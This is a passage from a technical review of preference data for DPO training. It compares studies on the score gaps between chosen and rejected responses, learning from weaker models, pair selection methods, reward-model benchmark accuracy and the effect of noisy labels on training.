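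A weaker version of the argument might still hold. If a model quickly learns to tell the highest response from the lowest, its own implicit reward gap will be large on later pairs too, and those pairs will get less weight. That would explain why the model learns less, but it wouldn't show that the model overfits.

Xiao and colleagues also point to the training loss, which was lowest for the highest-against-lowest pairs. But they trained for a single pass, so each pair's loss was recorded before the model had learned from that pair. A low loss on new pairs means that the model had learned to reliably tell good responses from bad ones in this data. Whatever distinction it had learned apparently had little effect on the AlpacaEval judge's decisions.

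The table allows a more direct test. The highest of 400 normally distributed scores lies about 3$\sigma$ above the mean on average, and the lowest about 3$\sigma$ below it. So the highest response against $\mu - 2\sigma$ has a gap of about 5$\sigma$, and so does $\mu + 2\sigma$ against the lowest. The win rates are 49.1 and 39.4. If the size of the gap were the problem, these two should be close. What differs is mainly whether the rejected response is the lowest of 400. The chosen response scores lower in the second pair too, but with $\mu - 2\sigma$ as the rejected response, that same change didn't hurt at all. (If the scores have a long lower tail, the second gap is wider than 5$\sigma$, which makes the test less clean.)

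A simple explanation is that the lowest-scoring answers are broken. Suppose 1% of a model's answers go wrong, for instance by repeating themselves or stopping halfway, and these get the lowest scores. The chance of drawing at least one is 5% with five samples, 18% with 20, 45% with 60 and 98% with 400. The rejected response would then usually be a normal but poor answer in small pools and almost always a broken one in the largest. A model can learn to avoid broken answers without learning to write better normal ones, and it already avoided them 99% of the time. The response at $\mu - 2\sigma$ would usually not be broken, because about 2% of normally distributed scores lie below that point and only 1% of answers are broken.

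The evidence for this is indirect. Wan and colleagues found that some prompts have a tail of very low scores, which is what occasional failures would produce. Cai and colleagues found that gibberish worked worse as a rejected response than real code written for the wrong problem. But Xiao and colleagues don't describe their lowest-scoring answers. Reading a few hundred of them would be an easy way to check. The reward model could also make its worst mistakes at the extremes of its range, in which case some of the lowest-scoring answers might be good.

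### The highest of many and the lowest of five

Xiao and colleagues propose a simple remedy, which is to take the chosen response from all $n$ samples but the rejected response from only five of them, picked at random. A larger pool then improves the chosen response without making the rejected one more extreme. Win rates rose for all four models as $n$ increased to 100. Between 100 and 200 samples, they kept rising for three models but fell slightly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Skywork-Reward scored the responses, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also improved before levelling off.

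For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five scores averages $\mu - 1.16\sigma$, although it is meant to approximate $\mu - 2\sigma$. The difference probably doesn't matter, since $\mu - \sigma$ gave 48.3 in the 400-sample test and $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave 49.1. Using the lowest of five seems to work because rejected responses from a wide range of scores work.

It's less clear that the extra samples are worth the extra compute. The paper reports a win rate of 49.1 for its method with 400 samples and compares it with the 48.2 that Meng and colleagues reported for ordinary DPO pairs from five samples. Xiao and colleagues got 45.2 when they ran the five-sample recipe themselves, so using 80 times as many samples adds roughly one to four points. After rounding, the 49.1 and the uncorrected win rate reported beside it, 50.2, also match the results for pairing the highest response with the one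 at $\mu - 2\sigma$, so they probably come from that pairing and not from the lowest-of-five rule.

On four academic benchmarks, a larger pool made no consistent difference. GSM8K accuracy was 76.9 with five samples, 75.2 with 20 and 77.3 with 200. The method didn't damage the abilities these benchmarks test, but larger pools improved results only in tests where a language model judges the answers.

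### Learning from two weak models

The chosen responses in those experiments were unusually good answers from the model being trained. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* examines whether a model can also learn from the gap between two responses that are both worse than what it normally writes. Under this hypothesis, imitating the chosen responses should not improve the model, because they are no better than its own, but training on the pairs should improve it to a level above the chosen responses.

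A pilot experiment supports this. The researchers removed every UltraFeedback response from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

In a cleaner test, the 8B model's own answers were the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers were the rejected ones. The 8B model could already write every chosen response, so it had nothing new to copy. DPO still raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3, and swapping the labels lowered it to 63.2. Both effects are small, but they go in the expected directions.

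At full scale, training the Tulu model on pairs with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and rejected responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter one raised its score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tulu 3's preference data raised it to 63.0, even though GPT-4o rated the chosen responses in that data higher, at 4.44 out of 5 compared with 3.98. Labelling Tulu 3's data with GPT-4o also cost about \$10,000, while the Qwen pairs were built without a scorer.

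The team then used GPT-4o's ratings to measure the average gap in each of 21 pairings of Qwen models. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale and then levelled off. Two pairings, which used answers from the 72-billion-parameter model as chosen and answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model as rejected, left the trained model worse than it started. Both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training, and the researchers suspect that the model was learning to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

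They also prove that the idea works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Every model here is a vector of weights that sorts inputs into two classes, and $\theta^*$ is the correct vector. A student $\theta_0$ learns to prefer the labels of a stronger teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect, because the two labels cancel. Averaged over all inputs, which follow a standard normal distribution in the proof, the update points in the direction

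$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. A higher cosine means a more accurate model. A small step in the direction $v$ makes the student more accurate if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\big\langle \tilde\theta_0^{\perp},\, v^{\perp} \big\rangle$$

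Here $\tilde\theta_0$ is the student's vector scaled to length 1, and $\perp$ marks the part of a vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. That part contains only errors. The left side is the useful signal, which depends on how much better one teacher is than the other, not on how good either one is. The right side measures how much the update would reinforce errors the student already makes.

With many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other, so the right side is close to zero and the student improves. The student must also stop training before it picks up too many of the teachers' errors. Real language models learn from much the same text and may well share errors, so if the analogy fails, I expect the assumption of unrelated errors to fail first.

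### Pairs from thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of choosing which two responses to pair. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered each UltraFeedback prompt. Some selection methods used scores predicted by a set of small networks built on top of a Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The average of the networks' outputs was the predicted score, and the spread of their outputs measured its uncertainty.

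The predictions only decided which responses to pair. An LLM judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, rated the responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average in each pair became the chosen one. The team then trained the same Tulu model that Pan and colleagues used.

The table shows the judge's average ratings and the percentage-point change in the model's average score on GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses.

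| How the method picks a pair | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely winner and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Two likely winners (DTS) | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | +2.3 | +12.8 | +10.3 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | +1.6 | −26.4 | +1.3 |
| Best of four against a random other | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | +3.6 | +13.5 | +18.1 |
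| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | +4.6 | +12.3 | +16.6 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | +13.7 | +9.8 | +14.5 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | +12.0 | +12.6 | +17.5 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | +12.7 | +15.8 | +18.1 |
| Highest against lowest of 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | +11.1 | +15.1 | +14.8 |

With DPO, the methods that paired two strong responses did worse than random pairing, although their chosen responses were better. The methods designed to find large gaps did far better. InfoMax also did badly, but it mostly paired weak responses, so its result doesn't show how well pairs of strong ones work.

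A separate test of the model pool gave a similar result. When DRTS could choose only among the 15 largest models, the gain fell from 11.2 points to 1.7. A pool of five of the largest models and five of the smallest gave a gain of 9.0 points. DPO gained little from the strong models' answers when there were no weak models to supply bad ones.

The ranking of the best methods is less certain. Over five random seeds, DRTS averaged +11.4 and DeltaUCB +10.1, both lower than their single runs in the table, so neither clearly beats pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The averages also depend mostly on AlpacaEval 2. Random pairs gained more than highest-against-lowest pairs on GSM8K (2.4 points against 2.2) and on IFEval, where random pairs gained 2.8 points and highest-against-lowest pairs lost 1.6.

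Gaps also matter less in general than the DPO column suggests. Random pairs came within 4 points of the best method with IPO and within 2 with SimPO. These runs used different learning rates and weaker penalties for moving away from the reference model, which may have let the model learn more from small differences. A builder who plans to use SimPO has much less reason to look for wide gaps.

The choice of labeller also mattered. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 83.9 on RewardBench 2, well above the judge's 74.4, but when Melikidze and colleagues used its scores as labels in early experiments, the trained models became significantly worse. They give no figures for this, but their results with the judge's labels may not carry over to datasets labelled by a reward model.

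### Selecting and ordering pairs by gap

Some methods seem to do the opposite and keep the pairs with the *smallest* gaps. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep about the tenth of a dataset with the smallest gaps. Training on that tenth beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of their comparisons. They tested reward models and language models on four datasets, including UltraFeedback and Skywork's preference data.

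They measure the gap as a difference in implicit reward, $\Delta$, rather than in reward-model scores. They calculate the implicit reward by comparing a language model already trained with DPO to its reference model. A small $\Delta$ means that this model hardly separates the two responses. A reward model might still score them far apart, so the finding doesn't directly contradict the others.

Qi and colleagues justify the method with the gradient of the DPO loss. Leaving out constants, each pair gets the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$, which is 0.5 when $\Delta$ is 0 and 0.12 when it is 2. Pairs with small gaps therefore produce larger updates. But the $\Delta$ in the gradient is computed from the model being trained, while the $\Delta$ they use for selection usually comes from a different model. The method may still work because pairs that are difficult for one model are often difficult for another,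 but the gradient formula doesn't establish that overlap.

This ranking is also risky because it starts with the most negative gaps, where the selecting model prefers the rejected response. Some of these pairs are hard and useful, but others are mislabelled. The method may be worth the risk with a careful labeller, but if an error-prone reward model labels the pairs, the model's labelling mistakes could be concentrated in the tenth of the data that the builder keeps.

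*ξ-DPO* (2026) suggests that no single threshold suits every dataset. It gives less weight to pairs once the trained model's own gap exceeds a margin $\xi$, which is set at a percentile of the gaps in the data. For Llama 3 data with small gaps, raising the percentile to 99.9 sharply reduced performance and made the model repeat itself. For Mistral data with large gaps, lowering it to 95 also made the results worse.

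A curriculum keeps all the pairs but orders them, usually from wide gaps to narrow ones. The idea is that a model should learn obvious differences before subtle ones. Testing this fairly takes care because the learning rate usually falls during training. In Pan and colleagues' runs, it peaked a tenth of the way through and then declined, so an easy-first order would also have given the easy pairs the largest updates. The order itself can be credited only if the curriculum beats the same pairs in random and reverse order, preferably with a constant learning rate.

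### Whether the chosen response still dominates

The four main studies measured gaps in different units and drew their responses from different places:

| Study | Source of responses | Source of labels | Gaps | AlpacaEval 2 before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Several models and some people | Skywork-Reward | 1.0 to 7.6 points | 12.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues | The model being trained | ArmoRM | About 1$\sigma$ to 6$\sigma$ | 23.8 |
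| *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* | Two Qwen models at a time | Model size | Gains level off near 0.55 out of 5 | 12.2 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Thirty models | LLM judge | 0.2 to 3.3 out of 5 | 8.3 |

Three of the studies started from the same Tulu model but measured its win rate as 12.7, 12.2 and 8.3, so even their baselines aren't directly comparable. (The figure for Xiao and colleagues is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.)

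Much of the disagreement disappears if widening the gap has diminishing returns. Pan and colleagues' narrowest average gap was about 1.0 point, between the low and worst tiers of the Open Assistant data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that still gives the chosen response a 73% chance of being preferred. They never tested pairs as close as the two strong answers in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Xiao and colleagues' results also change fairly little once the gap is wide enough, apart from the lowest responses. Pan and colleagues note that Khaki and colleagues got similar results whether they rejected the worst response or a random one, which fits the same pattern.

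Gap size can't be the whole explanation, though. Pan and colleagues' best-over-high pairs were only about 0.7$\sigma$ apart, yet they raised the win rate by 21 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues' pairs with a gap of about 1$\sigma$ raised it by 5 percentage points when the chosen response was the highest-scoring one, and by 11 when it was the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$. The 0.7$\sigma$ figure assumes normally distributed scores, for which the average gap between the best and worst of five is 2.33$\sigma$. That makes one standard deviation about 3.3 reward points in Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback pool.

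The source of the chosen responses probably explains most of this. Many of Pan and colleagues' best responses came from models stronger than the one in training, and imitating them without any rejected responses gave a win rate of 35.8. When there is that much to gain from copying, the rejected response can't add much. A model that trains on its own answers has less to copy, so it has to learn more from the contrast between them. Both cases are consistent with Pan and colleagues' theorem that DPO has nothing to learn when the chosen and rejected responses come from the same distribution.

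The claim that the chosen response matters most seems right when the two responses come from a varied pool of models and already differ clearly. It doesn't hold for near-ties, and it is a poor guide for someone who samples every response from one model.

### What remains in conflict

The studies disagree about what happens when both responses improve and the gap stays the same. Pan and colleagues gained 7 to 9 points this way. In Xiao and colleagues' 400-sample results, the better pairs did worse at every gap. At a gap of about 1$\sigma$, the highest response against $\mu + 2\sigma$ gave 28.4, while $\mu + 2\sigma$ against $\mu + \sigma$ gave 35.2. The figures were 42.3 and 46.8 at 2$\sigma$, 48.2 and 48.4 at 3$\sigma$, and 48.3 and 50.7 at 4$\sigma$. The highest score may be less than 3$\sigma$ above the mean, which would make the first gap in each comparison narrower than the second. The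 highest-scoring response of 400 may also not actually be better than one at $\mu + 2\sigma$.

Studies also disagree about using the lowest response. It hurt in Xiao and colleagues' large pools but worked well in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where the lowest of 30 had an average rating of only 1.6 out of 5. The lowest of 30 models' answers may be a small model's ordinary attempt, while the lowest of 400 answers from one model may be an accident. If so, the results are compatible, but nobody has compared the two kinds directly.

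One experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would train a single model on a fixed set of prompts, using one scorer to rate both the model's own answers and a separate pool of answers from many models. Within each pool, they would pair chosen responses at three score levels with rejected responses at several fixed score gaps below them, from near-ties to the lowest score. They would keep the number of pairs the same in every dataset and repeat the training with several random seeds and at least two values of $\beta$. People would also compare a sample of the pairs at each gap without seeing the scores.

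Training on the near-ties with human labels would show whether pairs with small reward gaps make poor training data because the reward model often mislabels them. If human labels made these pairs useful, label errors were the problem. If not, the responses were probably too similar to teach the model anything.

The researchers would replace each of the lowest-scoring responses with a coherent answer with the same score from a weaker model, so the gap would stay the same. If the win rate recovered, the original answers caused the drop, and a dataset builder could keep wide gaps by filtering out broken text. If it stayed low, Xiao and colleagues would be right that a gap can be too wide.

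## How accurate the rankings are and how to check them

The experiments on tiers and gaps all assume that a higher-scored response is usually better. Researchers test this assumption by having a reward model score responses whose correct order they already know from human votes, answer keys or careful construction. Pan and colleagues' oracle, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward, does extremely well on the best-known of these tests and much worse on newer ones.

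### Pairs and lists

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the scorer gives the better response the higher score, so guessing gets 50%. A best-of-n test is stricter. It presents one good response and several worse ones, and the scorer passes only if it puts the good one above all the others. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RMB*, define the two measures as

$$\text{Pairwise} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(w_i, l_i), \qquad \text{Best-of-}n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j} g(w_i, l_{ij})$$

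where $w$ is the better response, $l$ a worse one, and $g$ is 1 if the scorer ranks them correctly and 0 if it doesn't. One mistake makes the whole product zero. A scorer that gets 90% of comparisons right would pass only 73% of lists with three worse responses if the comparisons were independent. The real figure is usually a bit higher, because the same good response takes part in all three.

A best-of-n test resembles how a dataset builder fills the best tier. A five-tier experiment also depends on the full ranking of five responses, which neither measure tests.

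### What six benchmarks test

RewardBench, from 2024, is the pairwise test that most developers report. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor. About 70% of its prompts come from previously unreleased real conversations, which keeps them separate from the tests that developers run on finished language models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which combines human votes with questions that have checkable answers.

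| Benchmark | Task for the scorer | Source of the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two responses in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning | Existing test sets, checked by hand |
| RewardBench 2 | Pick the one good response out of four, in most of its six domains | Programs, LLM judges, majority votes and manual checks |
| RM-Bench | Pick the correct response when the two differ in style | Correct responses paired with subtly wrong ones |
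| RMB | Rank pairs and lists covering 49 kinds of request | Ratings by GPT-4 |
| PPE | Match people's votes, and separate correct from incorrect answers | Chatbot Arena users, and automatic checks |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct response to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding | Known answers |

The half of PPE with checkable answers most closely resembles a pool of candidates from a single model. For each of 2,555 prompts, it has 32 responses from one language model, a mix of correct and incorrect. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of responses were correct, so the scorer has to find ordinary mistakes among similar answers.

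RewardBench 2 also tests how a scorer treats equally good answers, which matters for tiers. Its "ties" domain has tasks with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The scorer should rate every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. A rule that ranks responses into five named tiers has no check for equally good answers, so it will label "red" best and "green" worst if those get the top and bottom scores.

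### The oracle's results

Liu and colleagues tested many scorers on all six benchmarks (counting the two halves of PPE separately) while developing Skywork-Reward-V2. The second column shows the version that Pan and colleagues used.

| Benchmark | Skywork-Reward 27B, version 0.2 | ArmoRM | GPT-4o as judge | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 94.3 | 90.4 | 86.7 | 96.4 |
| RewardBench 2 | 75.3 | 66.5 | 64.9 | 84.1 |
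| PPE, human votes | 63.6 | 60.6 | 67.7 | 77.3 |
| PPE, correct answers | 61.9 | 60.6 | 67.1 | 83.4 |
| RMB | 69.4 | 64.6 | 73.8 | 86.4 |
| RM-Bench | 67.6 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 92.8 |
| JudgeBench | 66.5 | 59.7 | 59.8 | 80.0 |
| Average | 71.2 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 85.8 |

The oracle's average of 71.2 includes RewardBench and falls to 67.4 without it. These averages are only a rough guide because the tests have different chance levels. Guessing gets 25% on most of RewardBench 2, so 75.3 there is a better result than 66.5 on JudgeBench. The best-of-four format also explains some of the drop from 94.3 on RewardBench to 75.3 on RewardBench 2, because a scorer with 94.3% pairwise accuracy would pick the best of four responses only about 84% of the time if its comparisons were independent.

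Two of the oracle's weaknesses are more worrying than its average score. On RewardBench 2's test of precise instructions, such as answering without a certain letter, it picks the right response 37.5% of the time. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style, it is right 42.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing, compared with 88.9% when the style favours the correct response. Tiers made with this oracle may therefore reflect style rather than correctness.

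Skywork-Reward-V2 led the open reward models on every benchmark when Liu and colleagues published these figures. An experimental version that also used discarded pairs with their labels reversed averaged 88.6. The developers tested their own models, but Malik and colleagues also rank the 8B model first on RewardBench 2, with the same average of 84.1, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. Both comparisons date from 2025, so newer models may now score higher.

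Accuracy also depends on the language. *COIG-P* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested the first version of the 27B Skywork-Reward on 1,040 Chinese pairs that people had selected and checked. The reward model got 55.7% right, while GPT-4o got 86.7%.

A low score against human votes partly reflects disagreement among the voters. Zhou and colleagues put typical human agreement on preference labels at 70–80%. If two people agree on 75% of pairs, and every pair is equally hard, each person picks the response the majority prefers about 85% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single vote only that often. On that assumption, the oracle's 63.6% corresponds to agreeing with the majority on about 69% of pairs.

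### From accuracy to misplaced tiers

A simple model shows what these percentages mean for tiers. Suppose that the quality $q$ of the responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution, and that the scorer reports $s = q + e$, where $e$ is independent, normally distributed noise. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, the scorer ranks a random pair correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

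This is the standard formula for how often two correlated normal variables have the same sign, applied to the differences in score and quality between two responses. The reliability is $\rho^2$, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences in quality. If a scorer ranks 75% of pairs correctly, $\rho = 0.71$ and $\rho^2 = 0.5$, so half the variance in its scores is noise.

Once a builder has scored two responses, the size of the gap matters too. If the higher one leads by $d$ standard deviations of the scores, the chance that it is really better is

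$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\,\rho}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With five normally distributed scores, the best and worst are 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, the best and second-best 0.67, and the second and third 0.50. Putting these average gaps into the formula gives the following table.

| Accuracy on random pairs | Reliability | Best really beats worst | Best really beats high | High really beats medium |
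|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 70% | 56% | 55% |
| 65% | 0.21 | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 70% | 0.35 | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 95% | 68% | 64% |
| 80% | 0.65 | 99% | 74% | 69% |
| 90% | 0.90 | Over 99% | 93% | 86% |

A mediocre reward model orders best-over-worst pairs fairly reliably but often misorders pairs from neighbouring tiers. At 75% accuracy, it gets 95% of best-over-worst pairs right but only 68% of best-over-high pairs. These figures ignore how much the gaps between tiers vary from prompt to prompt, and averaging over that variation lowers them to about 92% and 67%.

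The model assumes that the noise is equally large for every response and unrelated to the response's other properties. It also assumes that the accuracy figure comes from random pairs in the same pool as the tiers. Benchmarks don't supply such a figure. Many RewardBench pairs are easier to rank than random pairs of responses from a good model. The human votes in PPE compare 20 popular, mostly strong models, and may be harder to predict than votes on a pool that includes weak models.

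A ranking accuracy of 65% to 80% seems plausible for Pan and colleagues' tiers, but nobody has measured it. That much noise would make the high, medium and low tiers overlap heavily in quality, which would help explain why the rejected response's tier made little difference. It can't easily explain why the chosen response's tier mattered more, because the same noise affects the chosen tiers just as much.

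For a mixed pool, the most doubtful assumption is that the reward model's errors are independent. Zhou and colleagues left large models out of one mixed-pool experiment because they had seen the reward model favour a particular model's responses. This bias pushes thousands of responses into a higher tier together, so collecting more prompts would not average it out.

### Whether accuracy predicts a better model

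Frick and colleagues tested reward models in nearly the way dataset builders use them. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the same answers. Each reward model's scores were used to build a separate dataset, with the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen response and an answer at a random rank as the rejected one. The team ran DPO on each dataset, then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes on them and three models without this training.

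Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rating of 1,178 before training. Training on labels from the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, raised it to 1,216, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the original. ArmoRM's labels gave 1,189, and labels from the first version of the 27B Skywork-Reward gave 1,173, no better than the original. Pan and colleagues used a later version of Skywork-Reward and started from a model with no preference training, so this result doesn't contradict their large gains on AlpacaEval 2. But it does show that a reward model with a very high RewardBench score can produce preference pairs that don't improve the trained model for users.

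Of the measures Frick and colleagues compared, accuracy on human votes predicted the final ratings best, with a correlation of about 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with those ratings. But with only nine models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of many measures is likely to look better than it is.

The first 27B Skywork-Reward ranked the 20 Arena models much as voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Yet it picked the voter's favourite in only 56.6% of individual pairs, while simply preferring the longer answer achieved 59.8%. Its mistakes cancelled out in the model ranking, which averaged over hundreds of responses. In a mixed pool, a scorer can therefore put strong models' answers in high tiers and weak models' answers in low ones, and still be poor at judging which of two answers is better. Across the nine reward models,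 the ability to rank models had almost no correlation with the quality of the model after DPO.

Malik and colleagues found a much stronger link for best-of-n selection. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from the Tulu model that Pan and colleagues also trained, on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 average and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. This is encouraging for best tiers, since builders fill them by the same kind of selection. However, the 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, and a correlation over such a wide range can be high even if the good ones are hard to tell apart.

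Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train models with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good models. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the model being trained, or had been trained on very different prompts. The team advises builders to apply a top scorer's training recipe to their own base model, which is sensible but much more work than downloading an existing reward model.

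Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* why accuracy alone isn't enough in reinforcement learning. They prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores across the starting model's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. Training would therefore be very slow with a reward model that ranked everything perfectly but gave all the likely responses nearly the same score. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores could improve the true reward faster.

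The theorem doesn't apply to tiers built by ranking, because shrinking the spread of the scores changes neither the tiers nor what DPO learns from them. Razin and colleagues' other warning still applies, that a benchmark measures a scorer's accuracy on other models' responses, which may differ from its accuracy on the responses a builder has.

Earlier DPO experiments also gave conflicting results. Melikidze and colleagues got worse models from Skywork-Reward-V2's labels than from those of an LLM judge that was less accurate on RewardBench 2, while Pan and colleagues preferred the older Skywork-Reward's labels to a judge's. Wu and colleagues found that a 17-point difference in accuracy between GPT-4o and their own reward model, which got 69.7% on their Chinese test, hardly mattered. They used the reward model and GPT-4o to label pairs for about 1,000 prompts, and the resulting models scored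 5.26 and 5.32 out of 10. A larger difference might have appeared with more prompts.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

If a random fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the useful signal at the first step of DPO shrinks to $1 - 2\varepsilon$ of its full size, because every pair has the same weight at that step and each wrong pair cancels a right one. For example, the signal is halved if a quarter of the labels are wrong.

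The wrong pairs then gain influence. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels, and as the model learns the true order, those are increasingly the mislabelled ones. If the model prefers the better response by an implicit reward gap of $m$, a correctly labelled pair has weight $\sigma(-m)$ and a mislabelled one $\sigma(m)$. The two groups balance when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

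For $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the gap stops growing at 1.1. That is still a strong preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's becomes $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, times its value under the reference model. Random errors below 50% weaken the preference the model learns but don't reverse it, which may be why models trained on datasets with many wrong labels can still be useful. However, a real dataset usually contains each pair only once, so a model that trains for too long can memorise the wrong labels as easily as the right ones.

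Several losses try to allow for such errors. Write $\ell(w,l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss of a pair and $\ell(l,w)$ for its loss with the labels swapped. Conservative DPO and robust DPO combine them as

$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w), \qquad \ell_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The conservative version treats every label as probably but not certainly right. This stops the model from becoming extremely confident about any pair, but it doesn't undo the errors. When a quarter of the labels are wrong and $\varepsilon$ is set to 0.25, the gap stops at 0.5 instead of 1.1.

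The robust version does undo the effect of wrong labels on average. In expectation over right and wrong labels, the swapped terms cancel, leaving the loss on clean labels. But training is less stable. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ the two weights are 1.5 and −0.5, which makes updates noisier, and the loss of a single pair can fall without limit as the model grows more confident. IPO lies between the two versions. With a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels wrong, its best margin shrinks to $1-2\varepsilon$ times the fixed target.

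All of these need an estimate of $\varepsilon$ or a good choice of margin. A single $\varepsilon$ works poorly for tier data because the error rate varies with the pair of tiers being compared. At 75% accuracy, about 5% of best-over-worst pairs and 32% of best-over-high pairs would be wrong. A builder could use a calibrated score gap to set $\varepsilon$ for each pair.

A scorer's errors also aren't random, which is a more serious problem. On pairs like those in the hard part of RM-Bench, the Skywork oracle is wrong 58% of the time. Training on its labels for such pairs would teach the model to prefer style over correctness, and more data would strengthen that preference. The robust loss assumes that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, so it would reinforce these errors, which can be detected only with information from outside the scorer.

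### A second scorer

The easiest outside check is to rescore the pairs with another reward model. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, did this for five public DPO datasets using FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 preference data, FsfairX gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the fifth, which contains only code. The team reached similar main conclusions with an alternative reward model.

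This doesn't mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because FsfairX makes mistakes too. In the noise model, two scorers with independent errors agree on a random pair with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho_1\rho_2)/\pi$. If they are equally reliable and agree 75% of the time, each is about 82% accurate.

The same reasoning gives builders a way to estimate reliability without any human labels. They can score the same candidate pools with two reward models and calculate the correlation between the scores within each prompt. If the two are equally reliable and their errors are independent, that correlation is the reliability of each. With three scorers A, B and C, the assumption of equal reliability becomes unnecessary:

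$$\rho_A^2 = \frac{r_{AB}\, r_{AC}}{r_{BC}}$$

where $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between the scores of A and B. Correlations of 0.5 between A and B, 0.6 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C would give A a reliability of 0.75.

These estimates are usually too high when both scorers make the same mistakes, so the second scorer should have different training data and preferably a different base model. Even then, both may have learned the same biases from GPT-4's labels.

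Djuhera and colleagues used their reward scores, prompt quality ratings and task types to select a new mixture from the five datasets. The mixture was 30% smaller than the Tulu 3 data, and models trained on it did better on important benchmarks. The researchers say that misordered pairs harm performance. But their filter changed several things at once, and they found that filtering by reward alone or prompt quality alone was insufficient, so the improvement is only weak evidence about how much wrong labels harm performance.

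### LLM judges, known answers and people

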